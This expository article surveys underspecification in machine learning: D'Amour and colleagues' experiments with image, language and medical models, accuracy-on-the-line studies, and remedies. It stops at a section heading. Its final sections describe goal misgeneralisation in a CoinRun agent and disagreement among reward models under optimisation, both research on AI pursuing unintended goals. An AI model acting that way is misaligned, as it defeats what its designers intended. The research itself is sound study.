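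peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD).

The peak is 23 percent with βD = 2.5 and 40 percent with βD = 4. A hospital that planned for the first epidemic and got the second would have nearly twice as many patients as it expected.

The two diseases are very hard to tell apart until the epidemic is well advanced. When 1 percent of the population is infected at once, infections are growing at a rate of 0.292 per day for one disease and 0.295 for the other. If an analyst holds back a random sample of the early days as a test, both models predict them equally well.

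A program that fits the model starts with some values of β and D and adjusts them until the predicted curve matches the counts. It can stop at any pair for which β − 1/D is 0.3, so the pair it returns depends on the starting values. D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting values in different ways and obtained different distributions of predicted epidemics.

This example shows that underspecification can arise even when a model does not have more weights than there are cases. The form of the model is correct, but two numbers remain underspecified however many early counts the analyst collects. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would determine both. If doctors find that it is 10 days, then β must be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

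### Networks and genetic scores that tie

D'Amour and colleagues proved a similar result for a neural network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has one layer of hidden units, whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the weights from the hidden units to the output. When there are more hidden units than training cases, many settings of the output weights fit every case perfectly. Training selects the one with the smallest weights, so the only arbitrary choice left is the random draw of the incoming weights.

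When the network, the number of inputs and the training set are all large, nearly every random draw leads to the same held-out error. Yet for any particular draw, some small shift in the average input greatly increases that network's error and has less effect on a network from another draw.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each case has 1,000 independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and each network's mistake is a weighted sum of these inputs. The average squared error is then the sum of the squared weights, which we take to be 0.1 for both networks. If the average input moves a distance of 3 in the direction of the first network's weights, that network's error rises by 3² × 0.1 = 0.9, to 1.0. The second network's error stays at 0.1 if its weights point at right angles to the first's, and two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost always close to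 a right angle. The shift is small compared with the distance of a typical input from the average, which is about √1000, or 32. In the actual analysis, both networks learn from the same cases, so their mistakes are partly alike and the shift also raises the second network's error somewhat.

The proof constructs the shift to make one particular network perform worse. It shows that networks with equal held-out error can behave very differently, but not that changes in a real hospital or on a real camera would resemble the constructed shift.

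D'Amour and colleagues tested genetic predictors under a naturally occurring shift, from British to non-British participants. A polygenic risk score adds up small contributions from many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants form clusters whose members predict the trait about equally well, and researchers often keep one variant from each cluster. Using UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic records, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed only in which variant they kept from each cluster. The scores performed about equally well for British participants, but their performance varied more for non-British participants.

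Suppose variant A affects the pressure and its neighbour B does not. In one population people almost always inherit the two together, so B is as good a predictor as A. In a population with a different history, the correlation between A and B may be only 0.5, so B accounts for only 0.5² = 25 percent of the variation that A accounts for. Breiman's two hepatitis variables could also replace each other because they were correlated, but he had no second population to test which one still predicted well.

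### Fifty copies of an image classifier

The study's largest seed experiment on images used ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained it 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then tested the networks on copies of those photographs corrupted in various ways. On strongly pixelated copies, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the 50 accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst networks is about half a point on clean photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones.

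D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some of these tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on standard ones, though a factor of 24 is only a little over one order of magnitude. They also show that a network's result on one kind of corruption may not indicate its result on another, so choosing the network that handles pixelation best does not guarantee that it will handle blur well. They found a similar pattern in a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, even though only the fine-tuning seed changed.

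ObjectNet, another stress test, contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The 50 networks classified 25.9 percent of these photographs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Their average accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9 percent, so every run lost about 50 points, some 250 times the standard deviation between runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the ImageNet figure covers all its classes and the ObjectNet figure covers only the 113 that the two datasets share, but correcting for this would still leave the loss far larger than the variation between runs. Training ResNet-50 with a different seed would give almost exactly the same accuracy on ObjectNet.

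The labels for individual photographs were much less stable. Two of the networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 percent of the ObjectNet ones. Even so, they shared a substantial part of their errors on ObjectNet. They agreed on 49 percent of its photographs but can both have been right about at most 25.9 percent, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23 percent.

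The networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ImageNet photographs, so they already showed predictive multiplicity on familiar images, and the disagreement grew when the photographs changed. The random-feature proof and the early epidemic example come closer to showing models that agree until conditions change.

D'Amour and colleagues answer doubts about small spreads by arguing that varying the seed explores the set of possible models conservatively. Networks with a different design, learning rate or way of preparing the photographs might also reach 75.9 percent on ImageNet but differ much more on ObjectNet. The argument is reasonable, since Frohnapfel and colleagues' 10,000 decision trees also behaved too much alike until the training sample changed. But it shows only that the measured spread is a lower limit. The 50 runs can't show how much of the 50-point loss a different choice would recover.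 The loss may be structural, because clues that help on ImageNet are useless on ObjectNet, or it may come from a preference that all 50 networks share because of their common design.

### Language, eyes, skin and kidneys

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had held constant. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. They then tested how much the models relied on associations between gender and occupation. A model relies on such an association if, for example, it rates "a nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The strength of this reliance depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Someone who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it carefully may therefore inherit an association that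 is weaker in another, equally accurate pretrained model.

The medical experiments used fewer models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. On photographs from a camera type absent from the training set, the networks' performance varied more than their results on familiar cameras would have suggested. This shift is realistic because clinics buy new cameras while seeing the same patients. With only ten networks, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

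The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten networks that recognised skin conditions from photographs had stable overall accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues compared their accuracy for patients with different skin types. Some variation between networks within a skin type is inevitable, because each group is smaller than the whole test set. If the gap in accuracy between two equally good networks has a standard error of 1 point on 1,000 patients, its standard error on a group of 100 is 3.2 points.

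The p-values that D'Amour and colleagues report for the skin types give little support for differences beyond chance. According to D'Amour and Heller, some of the skin type labels may also be wrong, because trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs. The experiment thus leaves open whether the seed affects how well such a network performs for patients with darker skin.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much of the variation between runs comes from using a small test set, based on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller version, accuracy varied between runs by 0.80 points on a small test set and would vary by an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited one. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the variation came from the small test set for the smaller version but from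 real differences between runs for the larger one, so variation between runs is hard to interpret without a check of this kind.

The last medical experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records contain physiological signals, such as the result of a blood test, and operational ones, such as when staff ordered it. Doctors order tests when a patient worries them, so the order helps to predict an injury, but in a hospital with different routines it stops helping or misleads. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which read a record step by step, using five seeds for each of three network types. They then altered details such as the time of day of recorded events. This changed the predictions to some extent, although the hour of a laboratory test does not affect a patient's kidneys, and the size of the change varied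 among the 15 models. Because the type of network varied as well as the seed, this experiment covers a slightly wider set of models than the one on photographs.

D'Amour and Heller note that medical researchers already call testing a model on data from elsewhere "external validation", and that medical reporting guidelines have long included it. On this point, medicine was ahead of the machine-learning practice that the study criticises, in which researchers often tested models only on a random held-out sample.

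### The same experiment, twenty years after Breiman

In *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment for the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's article, D'Amour (2021) describes the project as a large-scale study of Rashomon effects under the name "underspecification". He had first read the article as a doctoral student and still returned to it from time to time, but he writes that he realised only after the project was complete that Breiman "had included a small version of this experiment" in the article. In that version, Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights. D'Amour therefore knew the idea of the Rashomon effect, but he and his colleagues did not model their experiment on Breiman's, which they credit as a precedent.

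Breiman also did not test his networks on changed data. The 2020 experiments included such tests, and so linked equally accurate models to changed conditions, a connection that he and Cox had missed.

D'Amour came to the question partly through causal inference, the study of how to establish what causes what. Researchers in that field often find that several causal explanations imply exactly the same observations, and they then say that the data do not identify the cause. D'Amour calls the analogy between this problem and the Rashomon effect inexact, but it fits the early epidemic well, because the counts do not identify which illness is present.

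In D'Amour's view, the differences between models grew over the past decade even as the models became more accurate. One might expect greater accuracy to shrink these differences, because a model that imitates nature more closely would have to work more like nature. This is partly true for familiar cases, where very accurate models have little room to disagree. But he argues that researchers gained accuracy by searching ever larger families of networks, and that the networks they found often rely on features that people cannot see or would not use to recognise an object. He and his colleagues suspect that many successful applications have much larger Rashomon sets than their experiments uncovered.

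Breiman thought the Rashomon effect mattered most when people used a model to learn about the world. D'Amour argues that it matters just as much when a company only wants to automate a task such as translation or credit scoring. The company may also need its model to work with a new measuring instrument, or to ignore a customer's sex, and high accuracy on held-out cases guarantees neither. He doubts that averaging the models, as Breiman recommended, solves this problem, because averaging contradictory causal accounts that fit the same data rarely gives the right one.

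## Is behaviour under distribution shift really arbitrary? Tests and remedies since 2021

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that held-out accuracy is an excellent guide to accuracy after many distribution shifts. They tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and random forests to the best image networks of the time, on held-out cases and on cases from a changed source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually fell close to a single line. If a random seed could decide how a model behaves on unfamiliar cases, held-out accuracy would be a poor guide.

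### Reading the plot

The line is straight only on a stretched scale. A model with 99 percent accuracy makes half as many errors as one with 98 percent, but on an ordinary axis the two almost touch. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted the probit of each accuracy, which is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with that probability. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The line is then

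probit(accuracy after) = slope × probit(accuracy before) + offset.

One example is CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that researchers built by closely following the procedure behind CIFAR-10. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216 for accuracy. They also did the same for agreement, the share of photographs to which two networks give the same label, and found a slope of 0.857 and an offset of −0.205. The two lines give these values:

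| Before the shift | Accuracy after, if this was the accuracy | Agreement after, if this was the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| 95% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| 99% | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Miller and colleagues fitted the accuracy line to 1,060 models and obtained an R² of 0.995, so the line accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in probit accuracy after the shift. R² was 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet's test set and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it only 1 to 80 percent of the training data moved it along the line. Where models fall this close to the line, a developer can choose the best model for the new source by its accuracy on the old one. Accuracy still drops, however, and a network with 95 percent accuracy before the shift loses about seven points on CIFAR-10.1.

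### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The cases of two classes form two round clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ gives each case a score, the weighted sum of its inputs. For the first class this score averages θ·μ and has a standard deviation of |θ|σ, so

probit(accuracy before) = θ·μ / (|θ|σ).

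The shift then moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies σ by γ. This gives

probit(accuracy after) = (α/γ) × probit(accuracy before) + (β/(γσ)) × cos(angle between θ and Δ).

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier, and the second scatters the classifiers around it. With d inputs, the cosine between a classifier's weights and a random direction is typically about 1/√d. In their simulation, with 100,000 inputs, the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, or a little over one percentage point of accuracy for a classifier that is 85 percent accurate.

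The argument requires the shift's direction to be unrelated to the classifier. If someone chooses Δ to point along one classifier's weights, the cosine is 1 or −1 and that classifier lands far from the line. D'Amour and colleagues used a targeted shift like this to prove their result about random-feature networks. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether a new camera or a new hospital resembles a random shift or a targeted one.

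### What agreement reveals without labels

Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracy of neural networks falls on a line under a distribution shift, the agreement between them does too, usually with almost the same slope and offset. The amount of disagreement after such a shift is therefore predictable, but it still grows. Two networks that disagree on 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs will disagree on about 11.4 percent of the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, and the line cannot be used to predict which ones.

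Measuring agreement requires no correct labels, so a developer can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled new cases. The developer measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the old cases and on the new ones, then fits a line to the pairs. If the fit is good, the developer uses that line to estimate each network's accuracy on the new cases from its accuracy on the old ones. Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 points on the new ImageNet test set. On CIFAR-10.2, another remake, the agreement line was significantly steeper than the accuracy line, and the average error was 3.9 points.

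Baek and colleagues do not know why the two lines match. The match appeared only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and linear models follow the accuracy line, but their agreement with one another follows a different one. Like any check based on disagreement, the method also misses mistakes that all the networks share.

### Shifts that break the line

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. A model must detect tumour tissue in images from a hospital that supplied no training cases and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy before the shift ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent after it. The variation remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so the random seed cannot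 be its only source. For this dataset, Baek and colleagues report an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so checking agreement first would have shown that the line was unreliable.

Random noise can also break the linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. Their simple model suggests this may happen because a classifier can do well by relying on a combination of pixels that hardly varies within a class, which equal noise in all directions obscures first.

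Accuracy under distribution shift can also fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every group that shared a pretrained network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the unseen one. The differences at the training hospitals were small, but the pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features.

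A calculation with the ink example shows how one change in the data can produce a rising line, no relation or a falling line. Suppose the shape of a lesion gives the right diagnosis for 90 percent of patients at every hospital. At a second hospital nobody marks lesions and half of them are cancers, so a model that relies on ink is right half of the time. Each model uses ink for a random share of patients and shape for the rest. The cells show accuracy at the first and then at the second hospital:

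| Accuracy of ink at the first hospital | Shape only | Ink for half the patients | Ink only | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90%, 90% | 87.5%, 70% | 85%, 50% | rising |
| 90% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 70% | 90%, 50% | none: equal before, different after |
| 95% | 90%, 90% | 92.5%, 70% | 95%, 50% | falling |

The middle row is underspecification. The last row is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure and Teney and colleagues call misspecification. Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts tend to produce rising lines and that falling lines become more likely as shifts grow and more clues turn misleading, though they describe this ordering as informal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data together with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

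Teney and colleagues looked for the same reversal in five other datasets, using ordinary training methods, and found it to some extent in four. They acknowledge that its frequency is hard to estimate. A 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues had compared many architectures and reported no trade-off on any dataset. When Teney and colleagues kept only those of their own models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the falling pattern became a vertical line, as in that study. Their broader criticism of earlier studies is that researchers who keep only the models with the highest held-out accuracy will miss any that have lower held-out accuracy but do better under distribution shift.

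### Many architectures and many seeds

Miller and colleagues find no clear contradiction with the 2020 experiments, because in both studies some shifts gave predictable results and others did not. The two studies also compared different groups of models. Different architectures can be tens of points apart in accuracy, whereas copies that differ only in their seed are a fraction of a point apart. R² measures scatter relative to the whole range of accuracies, so a wide enough range makes large differences between copies look small.

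A tight line across architectures can hide differences between training runs of the same architecture. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged 19.7 percent on the strongly pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is about 0.087 on the probit scale. Suppose a plot of many architectures had a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, so that about two thirds of them scored between 9 and 36 percent. If seeds were the only source of scatter, R² would be 1 − 0.087²/0.5², or 0.97, even though someone who trained ResNet-50 twice could easily get two networks 3 points apart.

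Held-out accuracy is also little help in choosing between copies. D'Amour and colleagues ranked their 50 copies on ImageNet and on ObjectNet and found a correlation of only 0.22 between the two rankings, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.47. The interval also included zero for every corruption they show. A developer can therefore use the line, where one exists, to choose between architectures but not between seeds.

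Miller and colleagues measured total accuracy, so their results also do not cover predictive multiplicity, such as the disagreement between copies of ResNet-50 on half of the ObjectNet photographs.

### An average against its best member

Averaging the predictions of several models is the oldest remedy, and it requires no knowledge of the shift. In the appendix to their study, D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of larger and larger groups of the 50 copies and compared each average with the best single copy. As the groups grew, accuracy improved substantially on ordinary photographs and also improved on the stress tests. But it took larger groups to beat the best copy on the stress tests than on ordinary photographs, and on pixelated photographs even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

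The size of the spread between models explains the difference. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. On clean photographs that is only 0.2 points, which an ensemble gains easily. On pixelated ones it is about 5.4 points, so the ensemble must reach roughly 25 percent accuracy to match the best copy. D'Amour and colleagues add that for familiar cases all the near-optimal models contain a right answer, so combining them should only help, but for unfamiliar cases some have learned the wrong thing. If 30 of 50 skin-cancer networks rely on ink and 20 on the border of the lesion, a majority vote will also rely on ink.

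The comparison favours the single copy in one respect, because identifying the best copy requires labelled photographs of the new kind. A developer without them can still average the copies, and will probably do better than with one picked at random. But averaging does not determine what the model should rely on, which is why D'Amour doubted it as a remedy.

### Stress tests as a way of choosing

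D'Amour and colleagues think selecting one model is often a better response to underspecification than averaging several. The developer trains several models, discards those with poor held-out accuracy, and uses a stress test to choose among the rest. For this to work, the test must represent the intended use. A clinic about to buy a new camera should test on photographs from that camera. A company that must ignore a customer's sex can change the recorded sex and check whether the prediction changes. This check requires no correct labels.

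A small stress test can make one model look better than others by chance. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 photographs from the unfamiliar retinal camera, against 3,712 in their standard test set. If ten networks each had a true accuracy of 85 percent on such photographs, their accuracies measured on 287 of them would each have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the networks' errors were also independent, the best of the ten would score about 3 points above the average by chance. Networks usually share some errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. The developer should therefore choose the model on one part of the stress test and measure its accuracy on another.

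A strict first filter on held-out accuracy can also remove the models that the stress test is meant to find. In the last row of the ink table, it would discard the model that relies only on shape before the stress test began. It does no harm in the middle row, where all the models tie.

### Knowledge and data that shrink the set

A developer can change the pipeline so that it returns fewer bad models, instead of choosing among the models it returns. D'Amour lists well-motivated constraints, additional variables and better data collection as ways to do this. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, greatly reduced the variation between models at the new hospital but did not eliminate it. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for this dataset use knowledge about the task and beat all of their own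 models at both the old and the new hospitals. The trade-off they observed therefore comes from one way of training, and a better method can avoid it.

Misleading attributes can be hard to remove. In the hospital records that D'Amour and colleagues used to predict kidney injury, about the same share of patients had an injury at every time of day. But staff took far fewer blood samples after noon, presumably from patients who worried them. An injury accompanied 5.4 percent of samples taken between 6 a.m. and noon, compared with 9.2 percent of those taken between 6 p.m. and midnight. A model can therefore use the hour as a sign of a doctor's concern.

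D'Amour and colleagues trained one more network without the time of day. It detected injuries as well as the others, scoring 0.368 against their 0.346 to 0.366. Yet they could still recover the time of day from the network's internal calculations with 85 percent accuracy, because other entries in the records reveal it. Deleting a column therefore does not exclude models that reconstruct it from other columns.

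More data from the original source cannot separate clues that always occur together there, but data from several hospitals can, and so can new cases made by editing existing ones to change one detail and the label.

### Training models to differ

All of these remedies work better if the pool contains a good model to begin with, and varying only the seed may not produce one. Teney and colleagues trained 24 linear classifiers at the same time on the features computed by one network, and minimised

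classification loss + λ × overlap between the classifiers,

with λ = 10. The overlap compares, for each training image and each pair of classifiers, how the two would react to small changes in the features. For a linear classifier, this reaction is just its list of weights for the chosen label. If one classifier has the weights (1, 0) for fever and rash and another has (0, 1), the overlap is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If both have (0.7, 0.7), it is 0.98. The penalty therefore pushes the program towards one classifier for fever and one for rash, even though both fit every record.

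This method uses only the old cases. Teney and colleagues mention others that encourage models to make different predictions, including *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini and colleagues, 2022). A program can train models to differ on unlabelled cases from the place where they will be used, and a few labels are then enough to choose between them.

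Suppose the walk-in clinic supplies the symptoms of 100 patients without laboratory results. Twenty have only a fever, ten have only a rash, and the other 70 have both or neither. The program first learns a rule from the first clinic's records in the usual way, and this happens to be "fever". It then searches for a second rule that minimises

error on the first clinic's records + λ × share of walk-in patients whom the rule labels as "fever" does.

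All four original rules make no errors on the old records, so only the second term separates them:

| Candidate for the second rule | Walk-in patients with the same label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "fever" | 100 | λ |
| "fever or rash" | 90 | 0.9λ |
| "fever and rash" | 80 | 0.8λ |
| "rash" | 70 | 0.7λ |

The program chooses "rash", the rule that fits the old records and differs most from the first rule. This choice depends on λ. A rule that reverses every answer of "fever" is wrong about all the old patients and agrees with "fever" about none of the new ones, so its total is 1. If λ is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, this useless rule has a lower total than "rash".

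The two rules now disagree about 30 walk-in patients, and the clinic sends one of them, who has only a fever, to the laboratory. If the patient is infected, the program keeps the "fever" rule; otherwise it keeps the "rash" rule. This step resembles query by committee, which also selects cases for labelling where models disagree, but here the cases come from the new source.

The program can choose only from the rules it has trained. If the infection follows "fever or rash", the test result favours "fever", and the program will then mislabel the ten patients who have only a rash. Training more than two rules and testing a patient of each disputed kind would reveal the mistake. Classifiers of photographs can differ in far more ways, and the program may use up its models on differences that no useful classifier would have.

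### Do larger pretrained networks vary less?

D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with BiT, the larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They fine-tuned it 30 times with different seeds. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
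| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies did not consistently vary less. The spread in their accuracy was a third of ResNet-50's on pixelated photographs, but more than twice as large on low-contrast photographs and on ObjectNet. The comparison is less clear than it looks, because ResNet-50 classified only 9 percent of the low-contrast photographs correctly, and accuracies near zero have little room to vary.

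Two copies of BiT gave different labels to 6.4 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 25.3 percent of the ObjectNet ones, compared with 16.0 and 50.9 percent for ResNet-50. This is partly because BiT made fewer errors, which left less room for disagreement. On ObjectNet, however, the disagreement rate was also smaller relative to the average error rate, at 53 percent of it for BiT and 69 percent for ResNet-50, so the copies of BiT shared more of their mistakes. They all started from the same pretrained weights, which may explain this better than their size does.

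Pretraining can also move a whole group of models to a different line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and satellite photographs, but followed a different one for photographs from wildlife cameras. They suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras in new places but are of little use for overhead pictures. They also discuss CLIP, a 2021 network trained on images and their captions, which did substantially better on shifted versions of ImageNet than the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts. When its developers kept the training data fixed and varied the architecture and the amount of computation, the models fell on a clear line of their own.

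## Equal fits and different behaviour in agents and language models, 2021 to 2026

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses one action after another and receives a numerical reward for the results. Just as two rules can fit the same records, two ways of behaving can earn the same reward throughout training and then lead to different results in new surroundings.

### A coin that never moved

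*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. It trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising one route. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

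Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though it were pursuing something other than the intended reward.

The agent still collects many coins, because the coin often lies on its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a replication with ten random seeds, and their agent earned almost the same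 reward when the coin was invisible, which supports this reading.

Instead of learning to get the coin, the agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues tested it on levels with a wall it could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was missing. Two parts of the same network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

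### A tie that training always breaks the same way

Langosco and colleagues connect their result to the 2020 study of underspecification. They consider goal misgeneralisation unavoidable unless the learner's inductive bias happens to match what its designers intended, because the training levels do not show which feature of the game earns the reward. Shah and colleagues likewise say that inductive bias and random effects determine which goal the agent ends up with.

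They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct in every level but underspecified, because several goals were consistent with it. They also treat goal misgeneralisation as narrower than underspecification, since it requires the behaviour to remain competent and coherent. Their definition does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal.

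Their simplest example needs no neural network. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her choices. It assumes that she gives each flight a score,

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × (1 if the flight is at night, otherwise 0),

and takes the one with the highest. Her true weights (a, b, c) are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The assistant finds the weights 1, −5 and 2. The third choice below is an added illustration.

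| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 7, no stops, night | **−10** | **9** |
| 1 | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | cost 8, no stops, night | **−11** | **10** |
| 2 | cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | cost 4, no stops, day | **−4** | 4 |
| New | cost 9, no stops, night | −12 | **11** |

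Both sets of weights fit Alice's past choices, because each time she took the only nonstop flight. When two flights are nonstop, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Copies of BERT and ResNet-50 diverged when only the seed changed, but Langosco and colleagues report that the unwanted behaviour in CoinRun was consistent across seeds. Although the levels fit two goals equally well, with this kind of network and training the agent learns the same one each time. As with the program that always takes the first suitable column in the table, retraining with new seeds would not reveal the tie.

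Varying the training data to distinguish between equally good fits works well if someone knows what to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for moved coins much more often. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough for the agent to reach coins elsewhere. Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment, where an agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

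Shah and colleagues point out that developers can't vary everything in training. For example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants instead of the meetings its user prefers. They also say they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples give little information about how common it is.

Armstrong and colleagues instead applied the idea of training models to differ. From unlabelled images of the new levels, their program produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level, and a person chose between them. After more training on the new levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70 percent of the time, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards. The result comes from a single game, and the method is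 a proprietary product of a company that employs some of the researchers.

### Reward models that agree until someone optimises against them

Language models also learn from rewards, but the rewards usually come from another model. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then use those scores to choose or train for better answers. The standard formula depends only on the difference between two scores:

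probability that people prefer answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 2 − score 1)).

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes no preference, so reward models can give different scores but the same preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed most of these differences with a penalty that keeps scores near zero, because averaging scores from several models would otherwise make little sense.

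A group that included D'Amour and Heller designed an experiment to test reward models for underspecification. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

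Next, a language model wrote up to 64 summaries of each post, and each reward model picked its favourite. Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score the same summary. For the largest size, the average scores were:

| Summaries to choose from | Reward model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
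| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than a single summary. Reward models with different pretraining scored that choice 1.68 higher. When choosing among 16 summaries, two reward models picked the same one 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40 percent if they did not. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how much equally accurate reward models can disagree.

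Some of this disagreement existed before any optimisation. Two models that are each wrong on 28.6 percent of held-out pairs can disagree on up to 57 percent of them. Even with only two summaries to choose from, reward models with different pretraining chose differently 22 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning gives better evidence that changed conditions affect disagreement. As a language model trained against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its answers diverged, especially when the reward models had different pretraining and only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

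### What five reward models fix

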